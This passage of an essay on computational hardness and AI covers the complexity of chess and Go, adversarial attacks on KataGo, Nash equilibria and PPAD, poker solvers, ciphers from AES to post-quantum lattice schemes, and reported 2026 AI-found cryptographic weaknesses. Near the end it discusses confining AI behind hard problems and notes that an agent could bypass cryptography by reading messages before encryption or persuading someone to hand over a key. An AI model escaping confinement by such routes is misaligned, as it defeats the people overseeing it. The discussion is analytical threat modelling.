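Such games represent the computation as a table with one row per step, where each cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. The table has too many rows to write out. One player claims that a certain cell in the last row has a certain content, and supports this by stating the contents of the three cells above it. The opponent picks one of these three claims to doubt, and the first player must support it in the same way, until they reach the top row, which both can read. The first player can always support a true claim with three true ones, but must support a false claim with at least one false one, so an opponent who keeps doubting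 false claims will end up with one that the top row disproves. Anyone who can tell which player has a winning strategy can therefore tell how the computation ends, even though the players only need to keep track of a few cells and their locations.

Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built a game of similar difficulty out of chess pieces. Rooks and queens move along narrow corridors between blocked pawns, and their locations represent the yes-or-no values in a logical formula. Each side has one king, but the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens increase with the size of the board.

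The proof assumes that a game can last exponentially many moves. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A rule like that limits the length of the game and puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Its hardness would then again depend on a conjecture, that P ≠ PSPACE. Very long wins do occur on the ordinary board, and the complete tables of seven-piece chess positions include a forced mate that takes 549 moves.

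The result for Go depends on which country's rules apply. J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. His proof relies on ko, a situation in which two players could capture stones back and forth forever. The basic ko rule forbids an immediate recapture. The rules of some other countries, including New Zealand, forbid a return to any earlier position, and Robson's proof does not cover them. In *Paper "Complexity of Go" by Robson*, a 2018 exchange with Saffidine, Tromp wrote that the question was also open for Chinese rules.

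These lower bounds cover any position that could arise on boards of increasing size, so they give no minimum number of steps for a 19 by 19 or 8 by 8 board. Checkers is also EXPTIME-complete when the board can be any size, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the ordinary game, with about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. In Go, exhaustive search has solved boards of up to 30 points and revealed errors in solutions by human experts.

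### Superhuman play without perfect play

To beat people at Go, a program needs good guesses about which moves to consider and who is ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo got both from neural networks. One network learned to predict the next move by training on about 30 million positions from human games. Another learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, using games the program had played against itself.

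A Go player typically has about 250 legal moves, so there are about 10<sup>24</sup> ways to play the next ten moves. Considering only five plausible moves at each turn reduces this to about ten million. AlphaGo narrowed its search in this way and concentrated on the most promising lines. It followed one line of play, estimated the chance of winning from the position it reached, and used the estimate to update the average score of every move along the line. It then chose the next line using these averages, plus a bonus for plausible moves it had seldom tried.

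AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, four games to one in March 2016. The next year its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat that version 100 games to none. Under the usual scoring, Go has no draws, so one colour must have a forced win from the start, and a perfect player would never lose with it. The version that beat Lee lost with both colours, so it was superhuman but not perfect.

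Nobody can measure how far today's programs are from perfect play on the full board, because nobody knows the perfect moves. But there is good evidence that some gap remained several years after AlphaGo. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free program stronger than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and relying on KataGo not to detect that the ring was in danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo. In 2024 the group tested three defences against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all three.

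Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, used computational hardness to argue that machines would leave plenty of work for people. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him as writing that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can push back that boundary "need never fear for lack of work". He added that intelligence is likewise a collection of tasks that vary widely in complexity, and that AI's most impressive successes so far were in games like chess and Go.

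Branwen replies that this argument "contains its own refutation", because chess and Go are hard in the sense Myhrvold meant and machines had already overtaken people at both. He adds that by 2018 a human partner no longer improved a Go program's play. This seems a decisive reply to the claim about work. The hardness proofs still hold, since no program plays perfectly on boards of every size, but they don't prevent machines from beating people, who don't play perfectly either.

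### What a Nash equilibrium is

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. In many other situations, people have to act without knowing what the others will do. Consider a penalty kick in football, with these chances of a goal ("left" and "right" are from the shooter's point of view):

| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shooter kicks left | 60% | 90% |
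| Shooter kicks right | 90% | 30% |

If the shooter always kicks left, the goalkeeper should always dive left, but then the shooter should switch to the right. No pair of fixed choices is stable. Now suppose the shooter kicks left two-thirds of the time, at random. The chance of a goal is then 70 per cent whichever way the goalkeeper dives. If the goalkeeper also dives left two-thirds of the time, the chance is 70 per cent whichever way the shooter kicks. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Such a combination of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium, and economists use Nash equilibria to predict how people will behave.

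John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, if players can choose at random. His proof doesn't provide a practical way to find one. As Constantinos Daskalakis points out in Plus Magazine's *elusive equilibria*, the theorem shows only that a game *can* stabilise.

Nash had proved something similar about Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy. Hex can't end in a draw, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show what it is.

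### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

Theorists couldn't use the usual method to prove that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard. Every game has an equilibrium, whereas a guest-list puzzle may have no solution. The usual proof would translate each puzzle into a game whose equilibria all revealed whether the puzzle had a solution. Nimrod Megiddo pointed out that, for an impossible puzzle, any equilibrium of the game would then be a short, easily checked proof that the puzzle was impossible. Most experts doubt that every impossible puzzle has such a proof.

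Christos Papadimitriou had defined a class called PPAD for problems of this kind. Its defining problem can be pictured as a building with 2<sup>n</sup> rooms, each with at most one one-way door in and one one-way door out. A visitor starts in a room that has a door out but no door in. The visitor can never return to an earlier room, so the walk must end in a room without a door out. There is no map, only a short program that computes which rooms come before and after any given room. The task is to find the end of this walk or of any other, and PPAD contains every problem that a programmer can translate into this task. With n = 100, the walk could pass through 10<sup>30</sup> rooms.

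Finding an equilibrium amounts to a walk of this kind. In the penalty game, every pair of strategies is a point in a square, with the shooter's probability of kicking left on one axis and the goalkeeper's probability of diving left on the other. An arrow from each point shows how dissatisfied players would change their strategies, and at an equilibrium its length is zero.

The search for such a point starts by dividing the square into tiny triangles and colouring each corner red, yellow or blue according to the direction of its arrow. If a triangle has corners of all three colours, its arrows point in conflicting directions although they start close together. They must therefore be very short, and the triangle lies near a point where the arrow vanishes. The search enters from the edge of the square through a side with one red and one yellow end. If the triangle's third corner is blue, the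 search ends there. Otherwise, exactly one other side is red and yellow, and the search leaves the triangle through that side. The colouring rules allow no other red and yellow side on the edge of the square, so the search can't leave the square and has to end at a three-coloured triangle.

The same method works when players have more choices, but the space gets much larger. If there are 20 probabilities to set, each to the nearest hundredth, the space has about 10<sup>40</sup> cells.

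In 2006 Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou published the reverse translation, which turns any building into a game by using players whose choices perform arithmetic. Suppose players x, y and z choose "go" with probabilities X, Y and Z, and the designer wants Z to equal X × Y. A fourth player, w, receives X × Y for choosing "stop" and Z for choosing "go", while z is paid for doing the opposite of w. If Z were larger than X × Y, w would go, so z would always stop and Z would be 0. If Z were smaller, w would stop, so z would always go and Z would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so Z equals X × Y in equilibrium.

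With enough such players, a game can imitate the program that describes the rooms, and its equilibria reveal where a walk ends. The three authors then compressed the game so that it had only three players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon managed it with two, which surprised many in the field. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete even in two-player games. (With three players, the exact probabilities can be irrational numbers, and *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that computing them belongs to a different class, FIXP.)

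PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-hardness. If P = NP, every problem in PPAD is easy, but PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP. Theorists believe PPAD is hard mainly because they see no general way to reach the end of a walk without following it, and because decades of work on several PPAD problems have produced no fast method.

### Jain's argument about markets

Kamal Jain, a computer scientist who worked at Microsoft, applied this kind of result to the economy: "if your laptop cannot find it then neither can the market". Papadimitriou makes the same argument in The Week's *Could economics benefit from computer science thinking?*

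A market is a large number of people and machines that react to one another. By the extended Church–Turing thesis, a computer could simulate all of them with at most a polynomial slowdown. If markets always reached equilibrium quickly, the simulation would be a fast method for finding equilibria. If no such method exists, some markets can't reach equilibrium in any reasonable time, and economists can't assume that a market is in equilibrium just because an equilibrium exists. Computational hardness therefore limits a whole society as well as a single computer. Several market problems are PPAD-complete, including computing equilibria in certain competitive markets and auctions.

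A market with a million participants has at most about a million times the computing power of a laptop, which would extend an exponential search only slightly.

The difference between the worst case and the typical case matters more. Some universities assign course places by computing an approximate market equilibrium in which students spend artificial money. That problem is PPAD-complete in general, but in 2023 Eric Budish, Aviad Rubinstein and colleagues published an algorithm fast enough to run such a market repeatedly and look for ways students could manipulate it. A computer can find the equilibrium here, so Jain's argument gives no reason to doubt that the market can reach it.

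The rules of a game can also affect how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Advertisers with limited budgets often take part in only a random share of online auctions. Finding an equilibrium for those shares is PPAD-complete if the winner pays the second-highest bid, but if winners pay their own bids, there is only one equilibrium and a polynomial-time method can approximate it. A market's organiser can therefore sometimes choose rules that avoid the hard problem.

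### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

People may not bother to change their behaviour for a small gain, so a market might settle without reaching an exact equilibrium. In an ε-approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategy, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1.

Such equilibria are easier to find. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that players with N possible actions each need to mix only about (log N)/ε² of them. If a player draws that many actions at random from an exact equilibrium and plays them equally often, the opponent's payoffs change very little, just as a modest opinion poll can represent a whole country. A solver can therefore check every short list of actions. For a fixed ε, this takes about N<sup>log N</sup> steps, which is more than any fixed power of N but far less than 2<sup>N</sup>. Ignoring constant factors,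 if N is 1,024, this is 2<sup>100</sup> steps rather than 2<sup>1,024</sup>.

In 2016 Rubinstein showed that nothing much faster is possible for some fixed ε. His result assumes PPAD-ETH, the conjecture that finding the end of a walk takes roughly exponential time. Despite its name, PPAD-ETH was not refuted along with the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new algorithms save only small factors in the exponent, which PPAD-ETH already allows for.

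Rubinstein's theorem left open the possibility that much rougher approximations are easy to compute. Li and Li's *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2026) gives a polynomial-time method for two-player games that gets ε down to about 0.31. The outcome is still far from stable, because a player could gain almost a third of the full range of payoffs by switching strategies.

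With more players, even looser approximations are hard to find. Deng and colleagues proved, again under PPAD-ETH, that for every ε below 1 there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time method can find an ε-approximate equilibrium. An ε of 0.99 is a very weak requirement, since any set of strategies satisfies an ε of 1. The result holds even if only a small fixed share of the players have to meet the requirement. Generative AI tools helped find the proof.

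Greater accuracy also requires more computation. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) shows that the method of checking short lists is close to the best possible even when ε shrinks as the game grows. The proof depends on two conjectures, PPAD-ETH and "PCP for PPAD". OpenAI proved the second in 2026.

People in a market know mostly their own preferences rather than everyone's payoffs, so they have to communicate to find an equilibrium. Yakov Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that in a game with many players who have two actions each, the players may have to exchange a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of players before they reach even an approximate equilibrium. This lower bound doesn't depend on any conjecture, and because it counts only communication, it would apply even to players of unlimited intelligence. Its weakness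 is that it allows each player's payoff to depend on the others' choices in an arbitrarily complicated way, whereas buyers in a real market can often base their decisions on a few prices.

### Traffic lights and correlated equilibria

A market could also settle into a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow recommendations from a shared signal and nobody gains by disobeying if the others obey. Suppose two drivers approach a crossing. If both go, they crash, and if one goes and the other stops, the one who goes is better off. A traffic light signals one to go and the other to stop, and each driver does best to obey as long as the other does.

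Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one, but correlated equilibria are much easier to find when a game's payoffs fit in a table. The unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of actions, and the condition that nobody gains by disobeying a recommended action is a set of linear inequalities in those probabilities, so linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time. In a Nash equilibrium the players choose independently, so the probability of each combination must be the product of the players' separate probabilities, and linear programming can't handle such products.

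Players can reach correlated equilibria without a traffic light. They can track how much better they would have done by replacing one action with another, and shift towards the replacements that would have helped. If everyone does this, the record of their play approaches a correlated equilibrium. This is an important limit on Jain's argument, because a market that is unable to find a Nash equilibrium may still reach another kind of stable pattern.

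The advantage shrinks in games with many successive moves, where a player has too many complete plans to list. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) proves that finding a correlated equilibrium over such plans is no harder than the hardest problems in PPAD. The problem becomes PPAD-hard if the equilibrium may use only a limited number of combinations of plans.

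### Poker

Linear programming can find a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, where the players have exactly opposed interests, as in the penalty game, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. This result doesn't extend to teams whose members choose separately. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that, with two players against two, finding a sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

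Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is poker for two players with fixed bet sizes. It is a zero-sum game, but its payoff table would be too large to write out. Even with equivalent hands merged, the game has about 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> decision points, and a complete plan for one player must specify an action at every point where that player acts. The number of such plans is more than a trillion digits long.

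In 2015 Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em. Their program played against itself and, for every action at each decision point, kept a running total of how much better it would have done by always choosing that action there. It then favoured the actions with the highest totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy of players who learn this way approaches a Nash equilibrium. The program could improve each decision separately, so it never had to compare complete plans.

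The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days and produced a strategy that is, in practice, as good as perfect. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand on average. Someone who played that well for 12 hours a day over 70 years still couldn't be statistically confident of being ahead.

Poker with more than two players has no such guarantee. Equilibria are hard to find, and a player who finds one may still lose money if the others do not play their equilibrium strategies. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented Pluribus, a program for six-player poker without fixed bet sizes. It also learned by playing against itself, then searched a few moves ahead during each hand. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won at a rate that its developers considered decisive, although nobody had shown that its strategy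 was close to an equilibrium.

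## Secret keys

Unlike Go and poker, ciphers are designed to resist computers. Cryptographers look for problems in which a nearly correct guess looks the same as a completely wrong one, so ciphers are the strongest case for the argument from astronomical search times.

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The method used by the most widely used cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is public, and only the key is secret. An AES key is a string of random binary digits, or bits, most often 128 or 256 bits long. A thief who copies an encrypted file and knows how its contents begin can test a key by decrypting the file with it and checking the first few words.

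A 128-bit key has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10<sup>13</sup> years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Shorter keys offer much less protection. DES, an older American standard, had 56-bit keys, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in 56 hours.

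| Key length | Number of keys | Time at 10<sup>18</sup> tries a second | Minimum energy at room temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.07 seconds | 0.0002 joules |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> years | 10<sup>18</sup> joules |
| 256 bits | 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>51</sup> years | 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules |

The last column uses a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of memory releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. If each try erases just one bit, trying every 256-bit key takes 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup> times as much, or about 3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules. Supplying that much energy would require converting nearly two billion stars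 like the Sun entirely into energy. A computer as cold as deep space would still need about 17 million such stars.

Landauer's limit alone doesn't protect 128-bit keys, because the minimum energy for the search is less than 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year. Today's chips use many billions of times more than the minimum to test a key. The limit applies to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing almost anything if each of its steps is reversible. Lloyd's ceiling of 10<sup>120</sup> operations doesn't strictly rule out a 256-bit search either, though it would take a computer on a cosmic scale.

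### Searching without clues

Suppose a cipher is a black-box problem in which one of N equally likely keys fits. The earlier figure of (N + 1)/2 tries on average is easy to prove. Until the solver succeeds, every answer is "no", so it has nothing to react to. Its plan therefore amounts to a list of keys in a fixed order. The right key is equally likely to be first on the list, second, or in any other place, so the average number of tries is

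(1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2,

or about N/2. The chance of success within m tries is at most m/N. For a 128-bit key and a year at a billion billion tries a second, it is about one in ten trillion.

A quantum computer can do better, because it doesn't have to test the keys separately. Lov Grover published the method in 1996. The computer assigns each key an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of getting that key when someone reads the machine's memory. All the amplitudes start equal. In each step, the computer first reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude by running the check on all the keys in combination. It then reflects every amplitude about the average, so one below the average ends up equally far above it.

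With four keys, each amplitude starts at ½. After the sign change, the right key has −½ and the other three still have ½, so the average is ¼. The right key is ¾ below the average, and the reflection moves it to ¾ above, which is 1. The others move from ¼ above to ¼ below, which is 0, so a single step finds the key with certainty.

With N keys, each of the early steps adds about 2/√N to the right key's amplitude, and the whole search takes about (π/4)√N steps. A 128-bit key takes 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> steps, or about 460 years at a billion steps a second. The steps must run in sequence, so splitting the search among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster. A 256-bit key takes 2.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> steps, which is close to the number of 128-bit keys, so doubling the key length cancels Grover's advantage.

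Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani had already proved that no quantum method can improve much on this. Suppose a quantum computer runs any method for T steps on a lock that no key fits. At each step, the squares of the amplitudes with which it tests the various keys add up to at most 1, so over T steps they add up to at most T. At least one of the N keys therefore has a total of T/N or less. Altering the lock so that this key fits can change the computer's state at each step by at most twice the key's amplitude at that step. Because the squares of the key's T amplitudes add up to at most T/N, the amplitudes themselves add up to at most T/√N, and the final state changes by at most 2T/√N. When T is much smaller than √N, the computer ends up in almost the same state whether or not the key fits, so it can't have found the key.

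This lower bound depends on no conjecture and applies to every solver that quantum physics allows.

### Real ciphers are not black boxes

An attacker who knows how a cipher works can do more than try keys. Newspapers used to print puzzles in which each letter of a message stood for another. There are 26 × 25 × … × 1, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, possible keys, and a computer trying a billion a second would need almost the age of the universe to go through them. Yet readers solved these puzzles quickly by hand. The most common symbol probably stands for E, and a half-correct key produces half-readable text, so solvers can tell when they are getting closer.

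The designers of AES removed such clues. Changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the scrambled message, in no visible pattern. Cryptographers have attacked AES since 1998. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found the first attack on the complete 128-bit version that beats brute force, but only by a factor of about four. AES has so far behaved very much like a black box, but nobody has proved that no much faster attack exists.

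Other ciphers can't avoid having structure. Two strangers on the internet share no secret key, so they start with a public-key cipher, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it. In RSA, which dates from 1977, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. The product is enough to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. The public number must be related to the secret primes, and an attacker can study that relation.

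Trying divisors one by one is rarely the best way to find a number's prime factors. For example, 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), so its factors are 83 and 97. The fastest known factoring methods for ordinary computers use many smaller calculations to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number being factored. RSA commonly uses 617-digit products of two primes. Trying divisors on a number that long could take around 10<sup>308</sup> steps, whereas the US standards agency NIST rates the difficulty of factoring it at about 2<sup>112</sup>, or 5 × 10<sup>33</sup>, steps. That is still far too many to carry out.

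The difference matters when people predict how long a secret will last. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated in 1977 that factoring a 125-digit product would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method and fastest computers of the day. In 1994 volunteers with better computers and methods factored a 129-digit product in eight months.

A large quantum computer would be much faster still. Peter Shor's algorithm of 1994 relies on a repeating pattern in the remainders when powers of a number are divided by the public product. Dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, then 2, 4, 8, 1 again. The pattern has length four, so 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (2² − 1) × (2² + 1), or 3 × 5, which gives the factors. For large numbers the pattern is extremely long, but a quantum computer can find its length in polynomial time, because wrong lengths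 cancel out and the right one is reinforced. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could factor a 617-digit product in under a week. Such a machine would be far larger than any quantum computer built so far.

### How SIKE fell

To prepare for such machines, NIST invited cryptographers in 2016 to propose post-quantum ciphers, which run on ordinary computers but should resist quantum ones. One candidate, SIKE, hid its secret in a long chain of steps between elliptic curves, whose points can be added like numbers. Its designers intended the smallest version to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit AES key. Cryptographers had studied the underlying idea for more than ten years when NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its evaluation in July 2022.

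Weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published a program that recovered the key of the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Users of SIKE had to publish some extra information about their secret chains, and Castryck and Decru saw that they could use a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani to recover the secret from this information.

The attack used existing hardware and existing branches of mathematics. The cipher had been weak from the start, but the people who knew it well had not connected it with the theorem. A more capable mathematician, human or artificial, could have found the attack years earlier and broken the cipher without the supposedly necessary search through 10<sup>38</sup> possibilities.

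Attacks can also fail under scrutiny. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which the leading post-quantum ciphers depend on. *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* records that within days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had independently found a bug, and Chen reported that he didn't know how to fix it.

### What security rests on

Nearly all modern cryptography requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes appears to be one. Nobody has proved that any exist, so the security of such cryptography depends on conjectures that certain problems are hard to solve.

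A proof would also have to settle whether P = NP. If P = NP, a solver could determine in polynomial time whether any key that starts with 0 fits the locked file, because a fitting key is easy to check and the problem is therefore in NP. It could then work out the second bit the same way, and after 128 such steps it would have the whole key. As with Dawkins's phrase, the solver would get feedback on each part of the answer separately.

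Adams writes that such a result would break all existing practical cryptography. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, is more careful, saying that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). This seems right, because a polynomial-time method that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps would be too slow for a thief to use.

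A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that the ciphers are safe, because it would concern only the worst case. Most theorists also doubt that factoring is NP-hard, so factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP.

### The message nobody can read

One old cipher needs no conjecture. Suppose Ann has to send Ben a yes or a no, and they have secretly tossed a coin together beforehand. If it came up heads, she sends her true answer, and if tails, the opposite. Ben knows how the coin fell and can read the message. An eavesdropper who sees "yes" knows only that the coin was heads and the answer yes, or that the coin was tails and the answer no. If the eavesdropper believed beforehand that the answer was yes with probability p, the probability afterwards is

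(p × ½) / (p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½) = p.

The eavesdropper learns nothing from the message. A longer message needs one coin toss for each of its bits, and the list of tosses is called a one-time pad. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the scheme is perfectly secret. A solver with unlimited computing power could try every pad, but it would get every possible message of that length, including both "attack at dawn" and "attack at dusk", and could not tell which one was sent.

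AES differs in principle because an encrypted English message can contain enough information to identify its key. Kontoyiannis estimates that English carries about 0.863 bits of information per character, but computers usually store each character in eight bits. The other seven or so bits are redundant, so each character gives a codebreaker about seven bits of evidence about the key. After about 18 characters, only one 128-bit key is likely to produce readable English. The key then stays secret only because of the amount of computation needed to find it.

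The drawback of the pad is that Ann and Ben must share a random bit for every bit of message they will ever send, and must never use any of them twice. Soviet agencies reused some pages of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

### The lattice results of November 2026

In 2024 NIST published two post-quantum standards based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Their security depends on a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker sees many equations in the same secret numbers, each with a small random error. Gaussian elimination would quickly solve the equations if they were exact, but the errors grow each time the method adds or multiplies equations, until they hide the answer. To save space,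 both standards use equations built from blocks with a repeating algebraic pattern, and cryptographers call the resulting grids structured lattices.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. They cover both structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern, and unstructured ones, which don't. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that an internal research version of Claude discovered the results and that AI models wrote computer-checked proofs of 132 main theorems. The most important result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the repeating pattern. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this pattern.

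CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, where n is the size of a block and the number of blocks is fixed. CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, is a panel of 21 cryptographers that formed that same week. This running time grows slightly faster than polynomial but far slower than exponential. If running times are written as powers of 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 roughly doubles the exponent for an exponential running time but increases it by only about a quarter for this one.

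The algorithm is still useless against the actual standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both use blocks of size 256 and reach higher security levels by adding blocks, and at that size the hidden constants dominate. CIRG estimated that attacking the smallest versions would take far more than 2<sup>1,000</sup> quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations but are still far beyond practical reach. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Its other findings strengthen the theoretical case for ciphers based on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

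So the weakening is large in theory but, for now, zero in practice. The gap between growth rates and actual instances, which helped solvers find the best delivery routes despite the hardness proofs, here protects the keys. CIRG expects improvements to the attack, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run, but still ranks them among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

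### Weaknesses that remain secret

Other findings have not been published. Scott Aaronson wrote in late November that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back cryptographic "bombshells", Basu and Sabin reported. On 2 December three US government bodies confirmed part of this in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, which said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat to it. The National Security Agency (NSA) sounded more alarmed in a separate release the same day. Schneier's (2026) *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* quotes its warning that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat".

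Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no cipher and are withholding their methods, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

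There are only rumours about which ciphers are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve ciphers are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects further hints. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken one such curve, P-256. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

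The rumour about P-256 could be true even if no one can read the traffic. Cryptographers call a cipher broken if an attack takes fewer steps than the cipher was designed to require. The best published general attack on P-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. An attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> steps would count as a break, but would still need about 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second. People outside the companies and governments involved don't know how far the unpublished attacks go.

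The findings the two companies have confirmed already pose a problem for the typewriter argument. New solvers found weaknesses that people had missed for years, though neither the mathematics nor the size of the key spaces had changed.

### Whether an agent needs the key

Adams expects cryptography to hold against any intelligence, because the problems it relies on are hard for every solver. Adams writes that "serious people are (mostly) not worried" about strong AI making it obsolete, and treats the missing proof of P ≠ NP as a minute loophole. The loophole is larger than Adams allows, since no one has proved that any practical short-key cipher is secure. SIKE, for example, looked secure until someone found an attack that broke it. But Adams may well be right about AES and at least some public-key ciphers, because an attacker's intelligence helps only if there is a weakness to find, and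 some ciphers may not have one.

Many cryptographic designs fail without anyone solving the hard problem they rely on. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) describes AI agents that propose attacks in large numbers and test each one exactly. It reports that eight published designs lack the security claimed for them. One was meant to commit a sender to a message, but the sender could later reveal any other message. Another, a voting scheme, did not protect voters from being coerced into showing how they voted. In every case the flaw was in the design, and the underlying hardness assumption survived.

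As Max H argued, an agent may not need to attack the cipher. It can read a message before the sender encrypts it, or persuade someone to hand over the key. Adi Shamir, another of RSA's inventors, said that cryptography "is typically bypassed, not penetrated". Keys can also be less random than they look. In 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed two lines of code that seemed to do nothing useful. As a result, for almost two years, affected computers chose each key of a given type and size from only about 32,768 possibilities, although the keys were as long as before.

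This reply is a serious problem for Adams's proposal to confine AI behind hard problems, because the people who hold the key can make mistakes and the software that uses it can have flaws. The reply is weaker when there is no key left to steal. Data centres sometimes retire an encrypted disk by destroying every copy of its key. If the key was random and no copy survives, a superintelligence that wants the data must find a weakness in the cipher or search through the 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys.

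## Proofs of open mathematical problems

A proof is much easier to check than to find. Mathematicians can write any proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose checker accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. In principle, anyone could therefore find a proof by brute force, running the checker on every possible text in order of length.

With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30<sup>n</sup> texts of n characters. A page holds about 3,000 characters, so there are about 10<sup>4,431</sup> one-page texts, and each additional page multiplies the number by the same factor.

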